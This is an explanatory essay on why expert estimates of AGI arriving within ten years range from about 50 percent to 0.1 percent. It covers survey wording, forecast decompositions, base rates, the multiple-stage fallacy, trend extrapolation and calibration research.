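In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had not asked the experts for that probability. It had given them descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

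A candidate's predicted vote share can be very different from their probability of winning. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) gives the example of a candidate forecast to get 52 percent of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points. The candidate has an 84 percent chance of winning, because the 50 percent needed to win is one standard error below the forecast.

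Bouchard noticed the problem in the AI survey, and another forum user, titotal, analyzed it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (LEAP is the panel's acronym). titotal imagined an expert who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The expert thinks the panel is 90 percent likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 percent likely to choose it by mistake if not. The expert's chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36 percent. The survey actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid", and the expert's answer to that could differ from both 23 and 36 percent.

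A question about shares can also hide a large disagreement. Suppose two experts both expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 5 percent to choose it otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 50 percent chance and the other gives it 0.1 percent. The shares they should expect are:

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 5 = 47.5 percent

0.001 × 90 + 0.999 × 5 ≈ 5.1 percent

Anyone who read these shares as probabilities would think the experts' odds differed by a factor of about 17, but they differ by a factor of 999.

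The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report within weeks. In the new text, the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid". But nobody can tell which question the panelists thought they were answering. titotal reports that one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and suspects that others did too. The institute replied that it wanted a question it could score in 2030, and that its main findings did not depend on this one. titotal accepted the rest of the report but suggested that future surveys also ask directly for the probability. The panel's 2026 AGI question avoids this error by asking for a probability, although it is still the probability of a verdict.

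A strict definition of AGI is unlikely to be the main reason for Bouchard's low estimate, because Bouchard gave a similarly low estimate for a much easier milestone. In the survey's "slow progress" scenario, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. That falls well short of Bouchard's definition of AGI. Yet in a comment under titotal's post, Bouchard guessed that the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 was also significantly less than 0.1 percent. The scenario does have many parts, though, and someone could reject it because of the robots alone.

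One of the survey's authors mentioned that some panelists thought AI had already reached the "slow progress" scenario in 2025. Those panelists had read the same description as Bouchard. He suggests that some readers count a task as done if an AI can sometimes do it poorly, while others expect professional quality every time. The survey's instructions did call for roughly professional reliability, but people can still disagree about whether a system has achieved it.

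### What people mean by the numbers

Some people say "50 percent" when they mean that they have no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that surveys get an unusually large number of 50s partly because people use "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, without meaning an actual probability. Someone who gives AGI a 50 percent chance for this reason isn't claiming that it is as likely as not. Their disagreement with a confident skeptic is about how much anyone can know.

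Asking about other dates helps show what a person means by "50 percent". Someone who forecasts a 50 percent chance within ten years should normally give a lower number for two years and a higher one for thirty. A person who says 50 percent for all three probably has no forecast.

In the same way, an answer of 0.1 percent can be a polite way of saying "no". At least half of the researchers asked about full automation within ten years answered 0 percent, but few of them can have thought it logically impossible. Many people would struggle to say whether they meant 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent, even though the two differ by a factor of ten, or more than three bits.

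The answer format can also greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The difference is almost 20 bits, about twice the gap between 50 percent and 0.1 percent. An author of the institute's AI survey considers this a special difficulty with measuring very low probabilities, separate from ordinary effects of phrasing. It may still affect a forecast of 0.1 percent, because people have little feel for probabilities that low.

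Answers given in words are even less precise. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that people who chose "unlikely" when "very unlikely" was available probably meant more than 10 percent. Another replied that people use these words too differently for anyone to be sure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives such terms fixed meanings, uses "unlikely" for 0 to 33 percent, a range that includes both 0.1 percent and the 2026 panel's 20 percent. The survey question also set no deadline and left out methods not yet invented, so the answers do not give a ten-year probability of AGI.

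### Checking whether a gap is real

A few questions can show how much two people with different estimates really disagree:

1. What probability does each person give under the other's definition? If the numbers then match, the disagreement was about the word "AGI".
2. Do both forecasts have the same deadline and conditions? One person may mean that AGI is possible to build and the other that it is on sale, or only one may be assuming that nobody slows development.
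3. Does each number give the chance of AGI itself, the chance that a judge will declare it, or the share of people who will?
4. What does each person say for two years and for thirty? If the answer never changes, it may just mean "I don't know" or "no".
5. Does a very small estimate stay about the same when the person gives it as "1 in X"?
6. How likely does each person think a much easier milestone is? If they are just as far apart on that, they probably disagree about how AI will develop.

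## Assumptions that lead to 50 percent and to 0.1 percent

Differences in wording explain only part of the gap. The rest comes from different world-models, the connected beliefs about AI and technology from which people derive their forecasts. Breaking each forecast into parts helps show where two world-models differ.

### Two routes to AGI

AGI could arrive by either of two routes. Current methods might be enough, meaning large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with more computing power, more data and better training. If they aren't enough, AGI needs a new approach. The chance of AGI within ten years is then:

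P = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Here q is the chance that current methods can lead to AGI at all, a is the chance that they do so within ten years if they can, and b is the chance that a new approach leads to AGI within ten years if current methods can't.

Someone who sets q at 0.6, a at 0.7 and b at 0.2 gets 0.42 + 0.08, or 50 percent. None of these inputs is extreme. To reach 0.1 percent, both terms have to be tiny:

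| What the forecaster believes | q | a | b | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are probably enough | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Current methods probably fall short | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 25% |
| They probably fall short, and a new approach would very likely take longer than ten years | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 8% |
| They almost certainly fall short, and a new approach would very likely take longer than ten years | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
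| They almost certainly fall short, and a new approach has almost no chance of arriving in time | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

Doubt about language models explains only a small part of the gap between the two forecasts. Cutting q from 0.6 to 0.1 halves the estimate, from 50 to 25 percent, which accounts for 1.6 of the ten bits between them. When q is close to zero, the estimate is almost equal to b, so a forecaster at 0.1 percent must think a new approach has less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing AGI within the decade.

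Language models that could never become AGI themselves might still help researchers find something that could. The estimate b includes this possibility, so a person who expects AI to do much of AI research may have a high b even with a low q. With q at 0.2, a at 0.7 and b at 0.45, the total is again 50 percent.

### Two skeptics about language models

A debate from October 2025 shows how much depends on b. In the forum post that put the chance of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1 percent, Bouchard mostly discussed language models, arguing that they memorize more than they understand, add little economic value, and gain less and less from being made larger. Those claims were about AI in 2025, and later events provide evidence for or against them.

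Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, skipped most of this because he doesn't think language models will lead to AGI either. He objected to a short passage near the end, where Bouchard wrote that a better approach would eventually come along, but that it was "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to working AGI within seven years, even if someone discovered it soon.

Byrnes suggested starting at about even odds that a new approach could go from obscure papers to AGI in seven years or less. He pointed to 2018, when today's kind of language model existed in little more than a paper or two and no AI could pass an eighth-grade science test. Within seven years, he wrote, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the idea, and the resulting systems could pass PhD qualifying exams and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecast of this would have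 sounded absurd in 2018, he argued. Researchers also have far more computing power and better software now than they did then. Another commenter doubted that tools built for language models would help much with a different approach, and Byrnes replied that some would.

Bouchard thought the example proved too little. Language models had improved a lot in seven years, but they still weren't AGI. Even among people who expected them to become AGI, most predicted it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen.

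Byrnes answered that this supported only a weak claim, that seven years might well not be enough. Bouchard's forecast needed a much stronger one, that seven years would almost certainly not be enough. Bouchard acknowledged that the post had given no argument for the stronger claim and called it an intuition from watching AI progress. The two then offered further comparisons:

| Offered by | Start | End | Years |
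|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | First GPT paper (2018) | Language models that pass advanced exams (2025) | 7 |
| Bouchard | Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks (1970) | AlexNet, an image-recognition system that made the method famous (2011, by Bouchard's dating) | 41 |
| Bouchard | The first work on artificial neural networks (1943) | AlphaGo's defeat of a Go champion (2016) | 73 |
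| Bouchard | Yann LeCun's research plan (2022) | Human-level AI, by LeCun's own estimate | At least 12 |
| Bouchard | Richard Sutton's research plan (2022) | A 25 percent chance of understanding intelligence, by Sutton's own estimate | 8 |
| Byrnes | Wilbur Wright's guess that powered flight was 50 years away | The Wright brothers' first flight | 2 |

Much of the variation comes from whether people count from the first idea, which gives decades, or from when a method begins to work, which gives years. Byrnes agreed that the whole process takes far longer than seven years. But many little-known approaches have already been in development for a decade or more, and he was asking how long it takes to get from the last paper that nobody notices to AGI.

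This suggests splitting b into two factors:

b = r × s

Here r is the chance that the right approach already exists or will appear soon, and s is the chance that it then becomes AGI before the deadline. If r is 0.4 and s is 0.5, their product b is 20 percent. Byrnes said he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had written "less than 20 percent". For b to be 0.1 percent, r has to be 1 in 500 if s is 0.5, or 1 in 100 if s is 0.1.

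The argument stalled here because Bouchard called r basically unknowable and declined to put a number on s, adding that predicting the content of a new scientific idea amounts to inventing it. But if nothing is known about r, then b is sure to be below 0.1 percent only if s is. Such uncertainty is as much a reason to doubt a confident low forecast as a confident high one. Bouchard did give some reasons for a low s. For example, unfashionable research struggles to get funding, and if AGI needs as much computation as a brain may use, few researchers could afford to test new ideas. These are reasons to expect delay, but it is hard to derive a figure as low as 1 in 1,000 from them.

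Two people who both reject language models as a route to AGI can still disagree widely. If one estimates 20 percent and the other 0.1 percent, they are eight bits apart in log odds, compared with ten bits between 50 percent and 0.1 percent.

### Base rates

A skeptic could defend a low b with a base rate, the frequency with which something happens among similar cases.

The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance. Davidson applied the rule to the 64 years of AI research up to 2020 and got a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But with no failures yet, the rule gives 1/2, so in 1956 it would have implied a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten. That is why Davidson's own model starts from a much smaller first-year chance, 1/X. To choose X, Davidson looked at the history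 of other projects:

| Comparison | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | More than 1 in 3,000; cautiously 1 in 300, optimistically 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Less than 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1 in 100, or less than 1 in 300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
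| Well-known unsolved problems in mathematics | About 1 in 170 | Least |

Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from the numbers by a factor of three or more. X affects the answer more than any other input. For the ten years from the end of 2026, Davidson's formula gives about 8 percent with X = 50, 2.6 percent with X = 300 and 0.3 percent with X = 3,000. By comparison, moving the start of serious AI research from 1956 to 2000 only raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent with X = 300.

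A skeptic could get a much lower number by counting failures from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to save themselves work since the first civilizations. With X = 300, that lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2 percent. Davidson rejected this result because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. After weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, Davidson got roughly 3 percent, not far below the original 4 percent.

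Counting years can't produce 50 percent either. Even Laplace's rule, which is overoptimistic, gives 12 percent for the next decade, because 70 years have already passed without AGI. To reach 50 percent, the coming decade has to contain about as many attempts as all of AI's history. It could if we measure attempts by the number of researchers and the computing power they use, because both have grown so quickly. In Davidson's central case, counting growth in research effort instead of years raised the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent, and counting growth in computing power raised it to 15 percent. The combination of inputs most favorable to AGI gave 28 percent.

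A commenter under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, called the model useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson had already answered this kind of objection, arguing that the results depend on the chosen inputs and would change little under a different model. But that makes the inputs more important, and people choose them largely by judgment.

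The model doesn't account for what AI can already do. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Someone impressed by today's systems would say the forecasts are too low.

### Chains of required steps

Another method is to list everything that has to happen before AGI arrives and multiply the probabilities. Ten independent steps with a 50 percent chance each give 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. A single such step would give 50 percent, so adding nine more is enough to account for the gap between the two forecasts.

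Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used this method to estimate the chance of what they call transformative AGI. They meant AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is already in use on a large scale. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps succeed:

| Step | Probability | Bits lost |
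|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.7 |
| AI can learn new work faster than people do | 40% | 1.3 |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 2.6 |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.7 |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1 |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5 |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% | 0.2 |
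| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5 |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.2 |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.1 |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **8.0** |

The cost of running the AI affects the estimate most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, and that computers were then about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by at most about 100 times in 15 years. They still gave low enough running costs a 16 percent chance, rather than one near zero, because AGI might need far less computation than a brain. If low cost were certain, their overall estimate would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 percent.

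The strict definition matters even more. If the question is only whether AI will be able to do non-physical work at any price, the steps about cost, robots and mass production drop out, and the probabilities of the remaining seven steps multiply to about 9 percent. This figure is rough, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose their probabilities for the full chain. Their deadline was also twenty years away, so their figure for ten years would presumably have been lower.

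Many people distrust such chains because of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term coined by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Based on Silver's numbers, Trump should then have had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but the estimate from prediction markets was 75 percent.

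Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in 2015. The mistake was in the later stages, because a candidate who has survived four hard tests is probably stronger than he first appeared. The same mistake can make a forecast of AGI far too low. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten steps a 50 percent chance because they don't know how hard AGI is. They think it equally likely that AGI is fairly easy, so that each step has a 90 percent chance, or very hard, so that each has a 10 percent chance. The chance that all ten succeed is:

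0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5 × 0.1^10 ≈ 0.17

The chance that all ten steps succeed is then 17 percent, not 0.1 percent, although each step taken alone still has a 50 percent chance. If the first step succeeds, AGI is probably in the easy category, and the chance of the second step rises to 82 percent. The forecaster gets 0.1 percent only by treating the ten steps as independent, when they all depend on how hard AGI is.

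Arbital lists other errors. A step may not be necessary if the event can happen another way. People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so dividing an event into enough steps can make it look unlikely, and someone who already doubts the event will be tempted to keep dividing.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if every step is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) defended the method after Yudkowsky criticized his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) works. He wrote that he had used conditional probabilities and had looked for alternative paths without finding any that mattered. Businesses also routinely use chains to predict what share of people will complete every step of a process, and do better than by guessing the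 total. He thought two supposed failures, Silver's forecast and his own, weren't enough to condemn the approach.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the objection and made the same defense. They accepted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, but said they had estimated each one assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, their 46 percent for chips and power was well above what they would have said without assuming that AGI was coming. They also kept the steps general to avoid ruling out other paths.

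One critic thought the steps about derailment were too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the first five steps only about a 1 percent chance of being complete by 2043, so the critic argued that if they were completed, it would probably be just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to interfere. Sanders replied that the derailments come earlier, in worlds that would otherwise have reached AGI on time. He conceded to other commenters that the paper's estimate of the risk from a conflict over Taiwan might be too high, and that giving explicit weight to some scenarios the paper had left out would lead to "much higher numbers". But even with no derailments, the probabilities of the first five steps multiply to only 1.1 percent. To reach a much higher estimate, a critic has to dispute the technical steps or argue that success at some of them would make the others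 far easier. For instance, an AI that could do AI research might both improve the algorithms and cut the cost of running them.

People who expect AGI soon can make the opposite mistake. If someone lists ten possible routes to AGI and gives each an independent 7 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52 percent. But if all ten routes depend on the same unproven idea, they will probably fail together, and the real figure is much lower. When a list of steps or routes is long, the assumption about how closely they are connected can affect the estimate more than any single probability does.

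### Extrapolating trends

Forecasts near 50 percent often start from how quickly AI has been improving. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi published a debate with Abram Demski, who Tsvi understood to give about a 50 percent chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029. Demski began by comparing GPT-1's writing in 2018 roughly to an elementary-school pupil's, GPT-3's in 2020 to a high-school student's, and GPT-4's in 2023 to an undergraduate's. If this trend continued, AI would soon overtake the best people in every field.

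Tsvi objected that these systems learn mostly from text that people wrote, so their progress could stop at about the human level. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as stated, but pointed out that AI companies had already changed their training methods twice to get past such limits. They first trained models on people's judgments of which answers were better, and later on problems whose answers a computer can check. Both changes came within about four years, and he expected more such changes.

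Tsvi asked what justified the step from "AI can do more and more tasks" to "AI will soon do truly new and creative work". At the time, both agreed that language models did poorly on questions that departed from the textbooks. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so examples from 2025 no longer settle the point. But the same question applies to extrapolating any trend, and it is easiest to see with numbers.

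Take the length of software tasks that an AI can complete, which had reached about 3.1 hours in METR's spring 2026 measurement of the Mythos preview. It takes 5.7 doublings to get from there to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours), and 9.3 to get to a year (about 2,000 hours). The dates then depend on how fast the length doubles:

| If task length doubles every | Month-long tasks after | Year-long tasks after |
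|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 7 months | 3.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 12 months | 5.7 years | 9.3 years |
| 24 months | 11.5 years | 18.7 years |

AI would reach year-long tasks within ten years unless the doubling time were longer than about 13 months, so the forecast depends little on the trend's exact speed. It depends on whether the trend continues, and on whether an AI that can do a year of software work is AGI or would soon lead to it. Someone who gives each of these a 70 percent chance gets 49 percent. Someone who thinks that no amount of success on such tasks shows an ability to learn as people do might give the second a chance of 1 in 1,000. Their estimate of reaching AGI this way would then be at most 0.1 percent, even if they were certain that the trend would continue.

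The key assumption about computing power is how much of it AGI needs. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs up to twelve factors of ten more than developers use today, with every point in that range equally likely, and expects developers to add four factors of ten within the decade. The chance of reaching AGI is then 4/12, or 33 percent. If the forecaster also thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the missing ingredient is an idea and not computing power, the chance of AGI falls to about 3 percent. Expecting computing power to grow by two factors of ten instead of four would have lowered the 33 percent only to 17 percent.

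Revenue measures how much customers will pay for what AI does. If AI companies together earned $100 billion a year and that doubled every year, after nine years they would earn about $51 trillion a year, close to half of today's world economy. Revenue on that scale would be strong evidence that AI was doing a large share of the world's work. But the extrapolation assumes that customers keep finding new uses at the same pace. If AI can replace only certain kinds of work, revenue will level off once it has replaced them. A few years of fast growth are compatible with both outcomes, so the assumption about where growth stops matters more than the current rate.

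Low investment in AI can also count as evidence against AGI arriving soon. Sanders argued that if investors thought an AI company had a 10 percent chance of capturing, for ten years, 10 percent of the value from a doubling of the world economy, that chance would be worth about $10 trillion. Investment and company valuations were far below that when he wrote, which suggested that investors didn't expect transformative AGI soon. Investment in AI has grown enormously since then, so the argument is weaker today.

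Demski's forecasts show that the trends alone do little to determine a timeline. He reported that his median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was decades away after he talked with Tsvi and less than ten years away after he talked with people who expect it soon. The published evidence was much the same before and after each conversation, but the world-model he found convincing had changed.

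### Where the two world-models differ

The methods share few inputs, but their answers depend on many of the same beliefs. Not everyone whose estimate is near 50 percent or 0.1 percent holds every view in their column. Two or three of these beliefs can produce most of the gap, even before allowing for model error (the possibility that the reasoning is mistaken).

| Question | Typical view near 50 percent | Typical view near 0.1 percent |
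|---|---|---|
| Can current methods lead to AGI? | Probably, with more computing power and improvements like those of recent years | Almost certainly not, because they learn too slowly and cope badly with anything new |
| What does success on more and longer tasks show? | General ability is growing | Companies have trained the systems heavily on similar tasks |
| If AGI needs a new idea, how long would it take to develop? | Possibly only a few years, given today's money, computers and researchers | Probably decades, as with many earlier ideas in AI |
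| Can AI that falls short of AGI speed up the search? | Yes, by doing much of the research | Very little, because research requires the abilities that AI lacks |
| How are the remaining obstacles connected? | Solving one will make others easier | Each needs its own solution, and several are far from solved |
| What mainly limits progress? | Computing power and engineering | Ideas that nobody has had yet |
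| Which past cases are the best guide? | AI since 2018 | The longer history of AI, including its many failed predictions |

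## When a very low or a middling probability is justified

Someone who thinks current methods cannot lead to AGI still has to decide how sure they are. A forecast of 0.1 percent allows for only one mistake in a thousand similar forecasts. Someone who forecasts 50 percent may know nothing that bears on the question, although the number sounds more modest.

### One mistake in a thousand

In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized people who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. He argued that they were claiming they could make a million similar predictions about the next hundred years of technology and be wrong only about once. Even leading scientists have a poor record of judging what is impossible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it.

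A probability of 0.1 percent would require a list of only a thousand predictions, or about 40 pages. The predictions need to be about as hard as the one about AGI, because anyone could fill 40 pages with safe ones, such as that nobody will travel to Neptune by 2036. A fair list would contain only technologies that well-funded researchers are trying to build and that some of them expect within ten years. It would be difficult to find a thousand of those, and more difficult to be confident that 999 will miss the deadline.

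Famous mistakes like Rutherford's are a biased sample, because people forget the many dull predictions that came true. Bouchard's October 2025 post lists predictions that were too optimistic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021, and many engineers expected driverless cars to be everywhere long ago. People who doubted bold predictions about AI have often been right. But even being right 95 percent of the time would not justify a forecast of 0.1 percent, which requires being right 99.9 percent of the time.

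It takes a long record to show that someone is this reliable. Suppose a forecaster has made n such forecasts without a miss. If their true error rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of that would be 0.999^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.1 percent, this chance has to fall to 5 percent:

0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

With a single miss, the number rises to about 4,700.

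Nobody has 3,000 resolved ten-year forecasts about major technologies, so a very low estimate has to rest on something other than the forecaster's own record. For some events, it can rest on natural evidence of how often they happen. Alexander accepted a one-in-a-million chance of an asteroid destroying the biosphere in the next century, because the geological record suggests that such impacts happen about once every 100 million years.

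### What calibration experiments found

Alexander's claim that nearly everyone is overconfident comes from laboratory experiments. In a common design, people answer a two-choice question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then state the probability that they are right. Alexander reports that people who said they were 99 percent sure were wrong about 20 percent of the time. Those who put their chance of error at 1 in 100,000 were wrong 15 percent of the time, and those who put it at 1 in a million were wrong 5 percent of the time.

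In other experiments, people give a range that they think has only a 1 percent chance of being too high to include the truth and a 1 percent chance of being too low. The truth should then fall outside the range 2 percent of the time. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed this research and found that the truth fell outside the range 20 to 50 percent of the time.

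People also do badly with narrower ranges. In a paper that dates from 1969, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (2013) studied ranges that should have had a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes their finding that twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside, which means the ranges were right about a third of the time.

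Overconfidence of this size would affect the two AGI forecasts very differently. Suppose a skeptic's probabilities for the arrival date form a bell curve centered on 2070, with a 0.1 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The middle half of the curve then runs only from about 2063 to 2077. If that range really has a one in three chance of containing the date, the curve should be about 1.6 times as wide, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 2.4 percent. A skeptic who starts at 0.1 percent would get the same result with any central date after 2036. But widening a curve centered on 2036 leaves the forecast at 50 percent. That forecast would change only if the center were wrong, for example because people who work on AI tend to be too optimistic.

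These experiments may exaggerate how overconfident people are. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a short test can include too many deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. People are most overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones. Weather forecasters, who had been stating probabilities every day for years, were quite well calibrated. But AGI forecasts are hard, and the people who make them get no daily feedback, so the weather forecasters' success gives little reason to trust them.

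### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A forecaster may also have an argument for 0.1 percent that doesn't depend on anyone's record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event if the calculation is sound. The underlying theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is:

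P = (1 − e)·p + e·f

Here p is the probability that the argument gives, e is the chance that the argument is wrong, and f is the probability the forecaster would then hold.

Suppose an argument concludes that AGI within ten years is impossible, so p is zero. If f is 10 percent, the forecaster can say 0.1 percent only if e is at most 1 percent (0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001). Other values of f put different limits on e:

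| Chance of AGI within ten years if the argument is wrong (f) | Largest e that allows an estimate of 0.1% | Estimate if e is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 20% (close to the 2026 expert panel's figure for 2039) | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2.6% (Davidson's formula with X = 300) | 3.8% | 0.13% |
| 0.3% (Davidson's formula with X = 3,000) | 33% | 0.015% |

Bouchard's post gives a confidence of "upwards of 95%" that the chance of AGI by 2032 is below 0.1 percent. If that confidence is exactly 95 percent, e in this formula is 5 percent, and an f of 10 percent brings the total to at least 0.5 percent. The total can be below 0.1 percent only if f is less than 2 percent.

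Bouchard's two numbers are therefore compatible in some cases. "Upwards of 95%" could mean 99.5 percent. Or Bouchard could think that the estimate, if wrong, is only slightly wrong, and the real chance is 0.2 or 0.3 percent. Such a low chance would be hard to defend if the mistake were large. Someone who discovered that language models were learning to handle new problems after all would have trouble keeping f below 2 percent.

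An allowance for error changes a middling forecast much less than a very low one. With e at 20 percent and f at 2.6 percent, an estimate of 50 percent falls to about 41 percent, a change of half a bit. An estimate of 0.1 percent rises to 0.6 percent, a change of 2.6 bits. The allowance should be made only once, so a skeptic who already considered possible mistakes before arriving at 0.1 percent doesn't need to raise the number.

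Alexander describes a group of investment bankers who made no allowance for their model being wrong. The model gave their trading strategy a 1 in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year. The financial crisis began the next year, and the strategy failed.

Some remote dangers remain very improbable under the formula. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, and argues that an estimate this low is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Suppose e is 1 in 1,000. Physics experiments don't normally destroy planets, so f, the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, might be one in a million. The total is then one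 in a billion, which is far larger than 10^−40 but still tiny.

### Small targets

Lotteries show that people can be justified in assigning very low probabilities. Suppose Bob holds one of 100 million tickets. The usual account of how lotteries work might be wrong, because the organizers might have rigged the draw. But as Alexander points out in an earlier post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, nobody has more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. His chance is still about 1 in 100 million, so f equals p, and the size of e makes no difference.

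Alexander compares playing the lottery to throwing at a dartboard with one tiny blue spot, which even a poor player can be confident of missing. A skeptic can't apply the same reasoning to AGI within ten years just because almost none of the programs that anyone could write would be generally intelligent. Lottery machines pick at random, while AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build one of the few programs that would be. Alexander describes a similar mistake about elections. Someone could have given Hillary Clinton a 1 in 150 million chance of becoming president in 2016 because about 150 million Americans were eligible, but that would have ignored the evidence that she was a leading candidate.

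Bouchard compared the chance of AGI to Jill Stein's chance of becoming president. Stein's chance was tiny, since polls had measured how few voters supported her and many past elections had shown how minor parties do. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how far away AGI is.

Several independent arguments can also justify a very low estimate. Alexander notes that Pythagoras' theorem has about 300 proofs, so even if each had a 10 percent chance of containing a mistake, the chance that all of them did would be 10^−300. A skeptic about AGI would need only two independent arguments, each sufficient on its own and with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, to bring e down to 1 percent. With f at 10 percent, that supports an estimate of 0.1 percent.

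Several arguments against AGI within a decade can together justify a very low probability only if each could be wrong independently of the others. A single improvement in training could at once fix several weaknesses usually cited in language models, such as slow learning and trouble with unfamiliar problems. Even if those weaknesses remain, a new approach could still lead to AGI.

### The case against refusing tiny probabilities

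Some people are too reluctant to give low probabilities. A user called komponisto argued this in January 2010 in *Advancing Certainty*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In komponisto's view, readers who had learned about overconfidence were now overcorrecting.

Part of komponisto's evidence was personal experience. After an Italian court convicted the American student Amanda Knox of murder, komponisto studied the case in detail and put the chance that she was guilty at 0.1 percent. Other users considered any number that low too confident, and komponisto backed down but later regretted it. Komponisto thought that people who had spent a few minutes on the case should have said something like 10 or 30 percent, but that someone who knew the evidence well could go much lower. Italy's highest court cleared Knox in 2015, which fits an estimate of 0.1 percent only slightly better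 than one of 5 percent.

komponisto also objected to the test of making a million statements, because it encourages people to picture themselves getting tired and making slips. A better picture is a computer that contains everything a person knows and judges thousands of cases in a few seconds. If the evidence supports 0.1 percent, feeling uneasy about the number isn't a reason to raise it. The chance that a model is wrong needs evidence too. Nor is it enough to say that great scientists have made mistakes. Lord Kelvin calculated that evolution by natural selection was impossible, but physicists now know where he went wrong and can avoid repeating it.

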